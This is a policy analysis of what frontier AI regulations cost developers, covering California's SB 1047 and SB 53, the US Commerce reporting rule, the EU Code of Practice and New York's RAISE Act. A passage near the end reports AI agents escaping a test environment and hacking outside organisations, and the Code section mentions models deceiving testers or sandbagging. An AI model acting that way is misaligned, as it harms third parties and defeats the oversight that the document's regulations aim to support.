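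In a related complaint, House Democrats said developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that didn't exist yet. The sponsors replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill didn't require developers to follow the guidance, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published some in July 2024. An earlier version had required developers to implement all such guidance, but the final text required them only to "consider" it. The change made compliance cheaper but left some uncertainty, because a company that followed every recommendation still had no guarantee that it had met its legal duty.

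The trade coalition objected that developers could be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's harmful uses of their models. The Assembly committee partly agreed. Under the bill's June text, the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned version of its model unless someone else had used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP on the fine-tuning. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety below that threshold. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI says a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that number. The problem is greatest for companies that publish their model weights, since they can't see what others do with them.

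The final text reduced this liability by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere and by requiring that the model "materially" enable the harm. But it also left liability for fine-tuned copies unclear. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a version of the original only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That would exclude the cheap fine-tuning that had worried the committee, although a court might still have found that the original model enabled the harm. Developers would have had to pay lawyers to assess how a court was likely to rule.

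Andreessen Horowitz overstated how many companies SB 1047 would cover. It claimed that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, but the bill defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model above its thresholds. It also argued that training costs at AI startups routinely exceed $100 million, but it based this on how much the startups had raised, and a startup can raise that much without spending it on computing power for one model. The firm's argument about legal fees was more persuasive. A large company has its own lawyers, while a startup that crossed the threshold would have to hire expensive outside ones.

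Until August, the bill would have required an executive to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms the model might reasonably cause and whether the safety protocol might fail to prevent them. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. He was right, because perjury has to be wilful, as Andreessen Horowitz itself acknowledged, and an honest mistake isn't.

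Executives would have had to decide which unlikely dangers to mention in statements made under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements longer and less useful. A critic from the startup world, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, said that perjury makes sense for statements about the past but not for forecasts about a general-purpose technology. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that legislators dropped the criminal penalty in August.

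Wiener understated when a developer could face a lawsuit. He wrote in July that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer failed to test its model or reduce the risk and "a catastrophe then occurs". But the June version of the bill also allowed a lawsuit over an imminent threat to public safety, and the final text let the Attorney General seek a court order for any violation, even one that caused no harm.

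### Why the paperwork mattered less

The amendments are the best evidence that legal exposure mattered more than paperwork. The August version increased the paperwork by requiring the first audits two years earlier and adding a duty to publish the protocol. But legislators had reduced the legal exposure by softening the standard, removing the perjury clause and narrowing the base for penalties.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was too early for this kind of regulation. After the August amendments, which included many of Anthropic's suggestions, he wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", as techyes reported. Other critics still opposed the bill after the threat of perjury was removed. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, and NVCA, the venture capital industry's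 trade association, asked for a veto in its *Request for Veto* (2024), dated 12 September.

To illustrate the expected penalty, suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing power to train a model and has a 5% chance of receiving a first penalty at the maximum rate.

expected penalty = 5% × 10% × $100 million = $0.5 million

The 5% is illustrative and probably too high for a careful developer, because the penalty required both a violation and actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. At 0.5%, the expected penalty would be $50,000.

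At 5%, the expected penalty is $0.5 million, about a third of The Future Society's €1.41 million estimate for evaluating and documenting a model of 10^26 FLOP. Companies may still have had good reason to worry more about the penalty, because they can budget for the cost of evaluation, while the penalty would be either zero or as much as $10 million. A small company might pay far more than $0.5 million to avoid that risk.

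A penalty set as a share of training cost also rises as models become more expensive to train. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power would face a maximum penalty of $100 million for a first violation and, at the same 5% probability, an expected penalty of $5 million. SB 53 instead has a fixed maximum, which legislators lowered from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

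Damages, which SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General recover, could have been much larger than the penalty. The bill's definition of critical harm included cyberattacks that caused at least $500 million of damage, and a 0.1% chance of having to pay that amount also has an expected cost of $0.5 million. Some of this risk would exist without the bill, because victims can already sue a negligent company. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would still add a lot of liability, since software companies currently limit theirs through contracts with their users. SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that shifted liability for a violation to someone else. But the victims of an attack on a power grid usually have no contract with the company that trained the model, so these contracts offer the least protection in the disasters that the bill was meant to prevent. Nobody has published an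 estimate of how much extra liability the bill would have created.

Suppose a new model will earn $1 billion a year, and legal review delays its release by one week. The delay postpones about $19 million of revenue ($1 billion ÷ 52).

This overstates the loss in three ways:

- The company may get most of the money later. If the model stays on sale for one year either way, the company loses a week of sales at the start and gains one at the end. Receiving $19 million a year late costs a little under $2 million at 10% interest.
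- Customers can keep paying for the older model in the meantime. If it brings in 80% as much, the week's lost revenue is about $4 million, even if the company never recovers it.
- Revenue isn't profit. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue on computing power to serve paying customers. Subtracting the same share reduces the $4 million loss to about $3.3 million.

The loss could also exceed $19 million if a competitor releases a better model that week and customers don't come back.

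The delay SB 1047 would have caused depends on the version of the bill. From 2028, the June text would have required an auditor's certificate before each release. If the auditor took four weeks and the developer couldn't use that time for other necessary work, the wait would have postponed about $77 million of revenue in this example. The final text would have required a yearly audit, but developers could have released models without waiting for it. It could still have caused delays because it banned releasing a model with an "unreasonable" risk. A developer unsure whether its model's risk was unreasonable could have kept testing and lost sales, or released the model and risked a lawsuit.

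### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's use of computing power and training cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so a law limited to the largest ones might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether companies used a model in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He warned about holding back innovation, but didn't give the cost of compliance as a reason for the veto. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

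His main objection could have led to a law that cost small companies more, if California had extended similar duties to smaller models it considered dangerous.

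## The US Commerce Department's 2024 reporting rule

While Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, the US Commerce Department proposed a much narrower federal rule. It would have required companies to report information but set no safety standard for models, so it raised few of the liability questions that had dominated the debate in California. Nearly all of its cost would have been staff time, which US agencies measure in burden hours.

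### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published the proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required the department to collect the information covered by the rule.

The rule would have required a company to report if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, or if it acquired or built a computing cluster with a very fast internal network and a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The cluster condition would also have covered companies that own large data centres but train no frontier models themselves.

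The rule would have required a company to email BIS every quarter about any such activity it planned for the next six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. These would have had to cover how the company protected its training runs from attack, who held the model weights and how they were secured, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company would have had seven days to reply, though it could have asked for more time. Once a company had nothing more to report, it would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

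The rule required companies to report the results of tests they had done, but not to run any, so it added only the cost of reporting. The penalties were also small. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), failing to report could lead to a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. By comparison, a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost millions.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the government's spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposal among rules at the final stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The proposal is not among the three BIS actions that the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* calls most important for the 2026 fiscal year, which concern AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones.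 It is unclear from these documents whether the department has dropped the rule. BIS could probably revive it without a new executive order, because its power to survey companies comes from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that remains in force.

### The official estimate of 5,000 hours

BIS estimated that complying with the rule would take 5,000 hours a year "aggregated across all new respondents", and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It gave no breakdown by task, no figure per company and no cost in dollars. This is normal for a small rule, because US agencies have to analyse costs and benefits in depth only when a rule affects the economy by roughly $200 million a year or more.

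Most people who cite the estimate say that each company would spend 333 hours a year. They get this by dividing 5,000 hours among the 15 companies that BIS thought might be covered, which assumes that all 15 would have to report. This figure is the minimum, since dividing the same total among fewer companies gives each of them more hours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, mistakenly called it the maximum that BIS expected.

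| Companies reporting | Hours per company per year | Cost per company at $100.61 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | about $33,500 |
| 10 | 500 | about $50,300 |
| 5 | 1,000 | about $100,600 |
| 1 | 5,000 | about $503,000 |

If the reporting burden were divided among the five to ten US frontier developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan count, each would spend 500 to 1,000 hours. Including the owners of large clusters would lower the average.

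A company's reporting workload doesn't depend on how many others must report. BIS must have assumed some workload per company, and dividing its 5,000 hours by the number of companies gives that figure only if the number is right. The word "new" adds to the uncertainty, because BIS had already sent a mandatory survey to AI developers in January 2024, and companies that had answered it would have needed to report only changes. BIS did not explain whether the 5,000 hours included those companies.

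### What an hour costs

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) converted hours into dollars using wages from the state economists' assessment of California's privacy regulations: $100.61 an hour for lawyers, $42.67 for compliance officers and $25.91 for office staff. If lawyers did all the work on the Commerce rule, 5,000 hours would cost the industry about $503,000 a year. At $56.40, the average of the three wages, the total would be $282,000.

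Both totals are probably too low for frontier developers, because employers also pay for benefits, offices and equipment, and AI companies pay their technical staff far more than these wages. At The Future Society's salary figure of €424,906 for a researcher who tests models, or about €204 an hour, the total would be just over €1 million.

Outside counsel would cost more than in-house lawyers because a law firm's hourly rate covers offices, support staff, insurance and profit as well as the lawyer's pay. The client also pays for the time the firm spends learning how the client's models and data centres work. Rinehart gives no rate for law firms, but he found that outside cybersecurity consultants charged $148 an hour, 2.6 times California's average wage for the work, and outside front-end engineers charged $395, more than four times the state's average wage for programmers. If a law firm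 charged four times the lawyer's wage, the 5,000 hours would cost about $2 million. The company's own engineers would still have to do some of the work, because only they know how they secured a training run and what their tests found.

Rinehart also quotes a much higher estimate from Peko Wan, chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency. She told a trade publication that the rule could cost companies between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At $100.61 an hour, that is roughly 5,700 to 8,100 hours. If she meant the cost to each company, each would spend more time than BIS expected the entire industry to spend. Rinehart doesn't explain how Wan reached her estimate, and her company doesn't develop frontier models.

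### The trade associations' objections

Three business groups told BIS in October 2024 that its estimate of 333 hours was too low. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, wrote that the figure "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved". SIIA (2024), an association of software and information companies, said that quarterly reporting took its members considerably more time than BIS expected. The Chamber of Commerce said the same after surveying its members.

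The Chamber gave the best explanation of where the hours would go. A company would have to coordinate the staff who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them, forecast customers' demand for computing power, and provide legal support. Split evenly among those five groups, 333 hours a year is about 17 hours each per quarter, or two working days. That looks tight when the company has to describe a new model, but more than enough when little has changed.

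None of the three groups offered its own figure. This weakens their case, because any member that had answered the January survey could have counted the hours it took. The groups also had an interest in a high estimate, since they were using it to argue for less frequent reports. The Chamber wanted one report a year, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted two. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30.

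Replacing quarterly reports with annual ones would have saved less than three quarters of the work, because a company has to gather the facts about a new model only once, however often it reports, and BIS said that a company with no changes could say so. But CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the draft didn't make clear whether a company had to keep filing detailed reports on a cluster it had already reported and was still using. CCIA suggested a short confirmation instead, which would have reduced the hours while still giving BIS any new information.

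SIIA also worried about start-ups. BIS had already answered this concern by pointing out that only well-resourced companies could afford so much computing power. That is right, though a well-resourced company can still have little revenue. In 2023, Anthropic's revenue was still below the $47 million that BIS gave as the upper limit for a small business, but the company was spending more than enough to cover several hundred hours of paperwork. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* raised a similar worry about open-source projects, whose informal contributors may not know who "owns" a model. However, few such projects could pay for a training run above the threshold.

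METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called the requirements "thoughtfully limited in scope" in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) and expected them to affect few organisations, if any. METR wouldn't have had to pay for the reports, and it did not estimate how many hours they would take. It also suggested that BIS ask for results on specific biology and hacking tests, which would have made developers' answers longer.

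METR and SIIA agreed that email needed better protection if companies were to use it for such sensitive material. An attacker who stole a report could have learned how a developer guards its model weights. Burden estimates include only the time companies spend preparing their answers, so they leave out this risk.

### Asking language models for an estimate

US agencies have a poor record of estimating paperwork burdens. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO found that 76 of the 200 estimates it examined did not convert hours into dollars, an omission BIS later repeated. One agency had underestimated the cost of its paperwork by as much as $270 million, and another estimate was more than 12 million hours too high. The agencies' own reviewers had missed significant errors. Rinehart adds that agencies often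 rely on their analysts' personal judgement and rarely check an estimate once companies start filling in the forms.

These findings are a reason to distrust the 5,000-hour estimate, but they don't show that the true number is higher, because the GAO found large errors in both directions.

Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, instead asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a company covered by the rule and estimate how many hours compliance would take in the first year and in later years.

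| Source | First-year hours | Compared with 333 hours | Compared with 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | 16% lower | 72% lower |
| Grok | 380 | 14% higher | 62% lower |
| Claude | 1,140 | 3.4 times as high | 14% higher |

The models' estimates for the Commerce rule don't support Rinehart's conclusion that they "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources". If the official hours are divided among 15 companies, ChatGPT's answer is below the official figure and Grok's is only slightly above it. If they are divided among five, two of the three answers are far below it. His conclusion fits his results for California's privacy rules somewhat better. For a risk assessment that the state expected to take 120 hours in the first year, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours, but ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours included the official number.

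The bigger problem is that nobody checked the answers against a real company. Rinehart took the idea from a study by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. They gave the models long interviews with those people and measured how well the simulations matched them. Rinehart's simulated compliance officers had no company records to draw on, and he had no actual hours to compare with their answers. He also reports a single first-year figure from each model for the Commerce rule, so readers can't tell how much the answers would have changed if he had asked again or reworded the question.

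The models may have been estimating different work. Rinehart notes that Claude listed more kinds of tasks than the other models, especially in staff training and technical evaluation. If some of those hours were for testing a model, they don't belong in the estimate, because the rule called only for the results of tests that a company had already chosen to run. That could explain part of the gap between 280 and 1,140 hours.

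Rinehart acknowledged much of this, calling all the estimates "heroic" and offering them as a gut check, not a replacement for official figures. They help identify tasks an agency might have forgotten, but the numbers are weak evidence, which also matters for the estimate he later made for New York's RAISE Act. Time sheets from a few companies that had answered the January 2024 survey would have been far better evidence than either his test or the official estimate.

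The estimates differ by very little money for a company that can afford a frontier model. At $100.61 an hour, ChatGPT's estimate comes to about $28,000 and Claude's to about $115,000. Even 10,000 hours, thirty times the usual figure, would cost about $1 million.

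## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union already requires far more of AI developers than the Commerce Department's questionnaire would have. Developers must test their most capable models and reduce the risks as well as report on them, and the authorities can fine companies that don't. These duties come from Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, which replaced the Parliament's Article 28b in the final law. Article 53 applies to every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market (the Act calls these companies "providers"). Article 55 adds safety and security duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

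*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains that legislators kept both AI Act articles broad so the wording wouldn't go out of date, which left companies unsure what they had to do. Thirteen experts therefore led the drafting of a code of practice with detailed steps, which the Commission published in July 2025. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must still comply with the articles in some other way. The articles have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 (Gil Gasiola, 2025, *The GPAI Code of Practice*).

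### Duties for every provider

Article 53 requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

Each model needs its own documentation, and the Code supplies a form for it. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, says signatories must fill in the form, keep it up to date, provide the relevant parts, and make sure the information is accurate and secure. Some of the information goes to companies that build products on the model, and the rest goes, on request, to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

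A company writes its copyright policy once, but following it takes engineering work for as long as the company collects data. Its web crawlers must follow machine-readable notices from sites that don't want their content used, and avoid sites on an EU list. The company also needs safeguards against output that infringes copyright, and someone to handle complaints.

The training data summary should be fairly cheap for a company that knows what is in its dataset. Even so, in August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published one, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some may sell only older models and be waiting for the 2027 deadline. Others may be more worried about lawsuits than about the work, because the summary is meant to help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their material.

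### One model under the Safety and Security chapter

The Code's third chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Soder and Prović report that its drafters meant to cover 5 to 15 providers, while about 33 models were already above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in July 2025. They call this a discrepancy, but one provider can have several models, so the number of providers covered may be closer to the intended range than the model count implies.

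Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what these providers do before and after a release:

| Step | How often | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Once, then a review at least every year | Final at least two weeks before release |
| Light tests during development | Continuously | At points the provider chooses in advance |
| Full risk assessment | Per model, and again after important changes | Before release |
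| External evaluation | Per model, with exceptions | Before release |
| Security measures | Continuously | Until the provider publishes or deletes the model weights |
| Model report | Per model, with updates | By release, or up to 15 business days later |
| Monitoring after release | Continuously | As long as the model is in use |
| Incident reports | Per incident | First report within 2 to 15 days |

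The framework covers the whole company. For each risk, it sets out levels of capability, the safeguards required at each level, and an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next level. Each year, the company reviews whether the framework still fits and whether staff have followed it. A developer can save drafting time by starting from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is free to copy. The November version also draws on California's SB 53. The company still has to decide which risks it will accept. It also has to pay yearly salaries for an executive in charge of monitoring risk, who doesn't run research or products, and for a board committee responsible for oversight.

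Most of the testing happens during the risk assessment. For every model, the provider has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. It must also look for other risks. Staff gather outside information on each risk, test the model, describe how harm could come about, and estimate how likely and how severe it would be. They then compare the result with the limits in the framework, allowing for a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the provider has to add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. No one can predict how many rounds a model will need, so the cost of the assessment is open-ended.

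The testers need a PhD, three years of relevant work, or similar experience. They also need enough computing power and access to a version of the model with few safeguards. They have to draw out at least as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could, which may mean training it further. The Code suggests that 20 business days are enough for most risks and testing methods.

Independent evaluators then test the model too. A provider can skip this step if a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed. To show that a model is no riskier, the provider compares the two on benchmarks and checks that it foresees no new way for the model to cause serious harm. This second exception could save a lot of money for a company that sells several smaller versions of its best model. After release,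 the provider has to give outside researchers free access for further testing.

The Code's security measures include encryption, access controls, background checks and staged attacks on the company's own systems. A provider is exempt from these measures if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

In the model report, the provider explains to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable. The report includes the relevant test results, at least five random samples from each evaluation, the safeguards, and plans for the next six months. A provider has to update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless their abilities haven't changed or a stronger model is less than a month away. New training or tools can also trigger an update. If such a change undermines the case that the model is safe, the provider has to finish a new assessment before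 releasing the change. For developers that improve their models every few weeks, this requirement could matter more than the six-month deadline.

The time allowed for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A provider has two days after learning that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code also requires providers to keep relevant records continuously, because much of the information may be lost by the time they notice an incident.

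### A rough price for one model

Neither the Safety and Security chapter nor the European Commission's official page about the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, estimates the cost of the steps above. The Commission promises signatories a lower administrative burden but gives no figure. The Future Society's estimate of €1.41 million for a model of 10^26 FLOP was for Article 28b, so it doesn't cover these steps.

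Some of its numbers are still useful. Suppose a provider assigns five testers to each of the four named risks for 20 business days. At The Future Society's salary of €424,906 a year, these 20 people cost about €654,000. Its highest figure for external evaluation adds €410,000. If the model report takes 1,000 hours at the testers' hourly rate, that adds €204,000:

cost per model = €654,000 + €410,000 + €204,000 ≈ €1.27 million

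The team sizes and writing time are guesses. With 20 testers for each risk, the total would be €3.2 million. A company releasing three models a year at the lower cost per model would spend €3.8 million, or about 0.03% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The added cost would be smaller for large developers, since they already run many of these tests.

This estimate leaves out computing power, security, monitoring, legal advice and delay. Delay could easily be the largest of these, but the Code offers some ways to shorten it. Providers can test during development and don't have to repeat work that is still valid. A provider that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can release the model with an interim report that explains why the risks are acceptable, and send the rest within 15 business days.

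### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. His objection to its reach has some merit, since the Code turns a short article into dozens of specific measures, and Gil Gasiola calls the provision on external evaluators controversial. Meta must still comply with both articles, though. It has to design its own way of doing so and persuade the AI Office that this is good enough, and Soder and Prović expect companies in that position to face closer scrutiny. Meta avoids the Code's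 deadlines but may well pay more for lawyers.

Signing the Code doesn't remove legal risk, because a company that follows it can still breach the Act. But for the first year, which ended in August 2026, the Commission promised to treat signatories that hadn't fully complied as acting in good faith.

### Fines and the first requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this date. The first requests for information, sent that August, included questions about Article 55.

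Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue is about $390 million, and a fine based on Anthropic's 2026 revenue could reach $1 billion or more. Even a 0.2% chance of a $1 billion fine has an expected cost of $2 million, which is more than the estimate above for assessing one model.

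Losing access to the EU market could cost a developer as much as a fine. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Anthropic's revenue is roughly $1.3 billion a week. Assuming a fifth of that comes from the EU, four weeks off the EU market would cost it about $1 billion in revenue.

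So far the Commission has only requested information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, perhaps because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend. The AI Office asked about training data, and it also asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The requests are formally called "simple", but Mätzler warns that they were less simple than the name suggests. Answering them requires staff time and legal fees, and a company that gives incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

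The Commission then turned to incidents from the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

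The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January. In Newsit's account of the same report, *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Commission spokesperson says the Commission has sent only requests for information. The Commission hasn't fined anyone under these rules.

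Any case would have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the press that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If so, a developer can't know in advance whether the Act will apply to a given test, because that depends on whether the model gets out. The cautious response is to apply the Act's safeguards to all internal testing, which would cost much more than applying them only to finished products.

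### Smaller European providers

The EU's threshold depends on computing power alone. A company like the French developer Mistral could therefore come under Article 55 with a small fraction of OpenAI's revenue, while the $500 million revenue test in California and New York would keep it out of the category of large frontier developers. Training a model that reaches the EU threshold is also getting cheaper. At mid-2024 prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million. The €1.27 million estimate for assessing one model is about a fifth of that.

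For a European provider with €100 million in revenue and one new model a year, the same €1.27 million is 1.3% of revenue, more than a hundred times the share OpenAI would pay for one model. The provider's maximum fine is also higher relative to its size. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, €15 million is more than 3% of turnover, and this provider could be fined up to 15%. The Commission can set a much lower fine, but a careful company has to plan for the maximum.

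The Code makes some allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps. SMEs generally have fewer than 250 employees and small mid-caps fewer than 750, and both must also meet limits on turnover or assets. These companies can write a less detailed model report and give oversight to one board member instead of a committee. They can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, and the AI Act allows them simpler ways to comply. These allowances mainly reduce paperwork and do not excuse a small company from testing its model or protecting the weights, which are likely to be the larger costs. A successful developer could also outgrow the allowances long before it earns as much as its American competitors.

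Two exceptions open to all providers may help smaller ones more. A provider doesn't need the Code's security measures if its model is weaker than the best one available for download. It can also skip external evaluation if its model is no riskier than one already assessed under the Code. But the provider needs detailed knowledge of the earlier model, including its weights, so it will usually have to compare the new model with one of its own. A European developer, for example, couldn't use OpenAI's report to skip external evaluation of a similar model. Large companies will probably benefit most from this second exception because they have more assessed models to compare with.

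Smaller providers could also share the cost of testing. The Code encourages companies to pool evaluation methods and infrastructure, and lets them base their forecasts of future capabilities on joint work. If four companies split the cost of designing a test for biological risks equally, each would pay a quarter, but each would still have to run the test on its own model.

### Letting AI do the compliance work

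Compliance may also get cheaper as AI systems take over some of it. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that forecasts of compliance costs are too high if they ignore what AI will be able to do. Its two authors, who generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, expect AI agents to run safety tests, look for security weaknesses, write transparency reports, monitor for incidents, track changes in the law and correspond with regulators.

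An AI agent could do much of the work under the Code, such as drafting a model report from test results, keeping the change log and searching usage records for signs of an incident. Fully automating the writing would save €204,000, or 16% of the €1.27 million estimate. Halving the cost of internal testing as well would reduce the total to about €740,000.

The paper cites the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, a rule for power stations, as a precedent for falling compliance costs. Complying with the plan turned out to be much cheaper than officials had expected, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. But a government that passes a rule hoping compliance will become cheaper might be wrong, and companies would then have to pay the cost.

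The paper therefore proposes an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until software can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. In its example, a law restricts the export of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law takes effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that a tool can identify such models. The tool must be available to every company for at most $10,000 per model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each.

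The trigger has an advantage over a compute threshold for small companies because it is meant to cap the cost for everyone, whereas a threshold only limits who pays. With the trigger, software companies would also know that there will be a market for compliance tools. As a further incentive, regulators could inspect companies that use an approved tool less often, or presume that they are complying unless there is evidence against it.

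The main objection, which the authors acknowledge, is that dangerous models may arrive before the tool does. The law would then be suspended just when people needed it. Proving that the tool is accurate enough would also be hard. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, testers would need to try it on about 300 dangerous models without a miss (0.99^300 ≈ 5%). In July 2025 there were only about 33 models of any kind above the EU's threshold. A regulator would have to accept weaker evidence or wait for years.

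Article 55 is already in force, so a trigger could no longer delay it. A trigger might suit a future extension of its duties to smaller models, where low revenue makes the cost of compliance harder to bear.

Even very capable AI agents would not remove all of the costs. They can't guard a data centre, and some tests need people to try to misuse the model. They also can't shorten a waiting period fixed by law, such as the six-month delay before releasing model weights that the paper gives as an example. Under the Code, people would still have to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and independent evaluators would still need to be separate from the provider and its software.

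Cheaper testing may also lead to more testing. The Code requires evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art", so when better tests become affordable and leading developers adopt them, other providers have to do the same. A company could automate half of today's testing work, only for the expected amount to double. It would also need to check the agents that run the tests. The Code requires providers to guard against models that deceive their testers or deliberately perform badly, and a provider that uses one of its own models to test the next has to rule out this behaviour in both.

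## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York require much less of developers than the EU does. Neither state tells a company which tests to run, how well to guard its model weights or how much risk is too much. A large developer must write its own rules, publish them and follow them. California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and since its amendment in March 2026 it has closely resembled SB 53. Comparing the two therefore gives a fair idea of how much a second state law adds to the cost of the first.

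### Duties under SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Some of its duties apply to every frontier developer. Others apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The table follows the analysis that legislators had before them, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

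| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it, review it every year, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days |
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company | Summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
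| Risks from the company's own use of its models | No duty | Confidential summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
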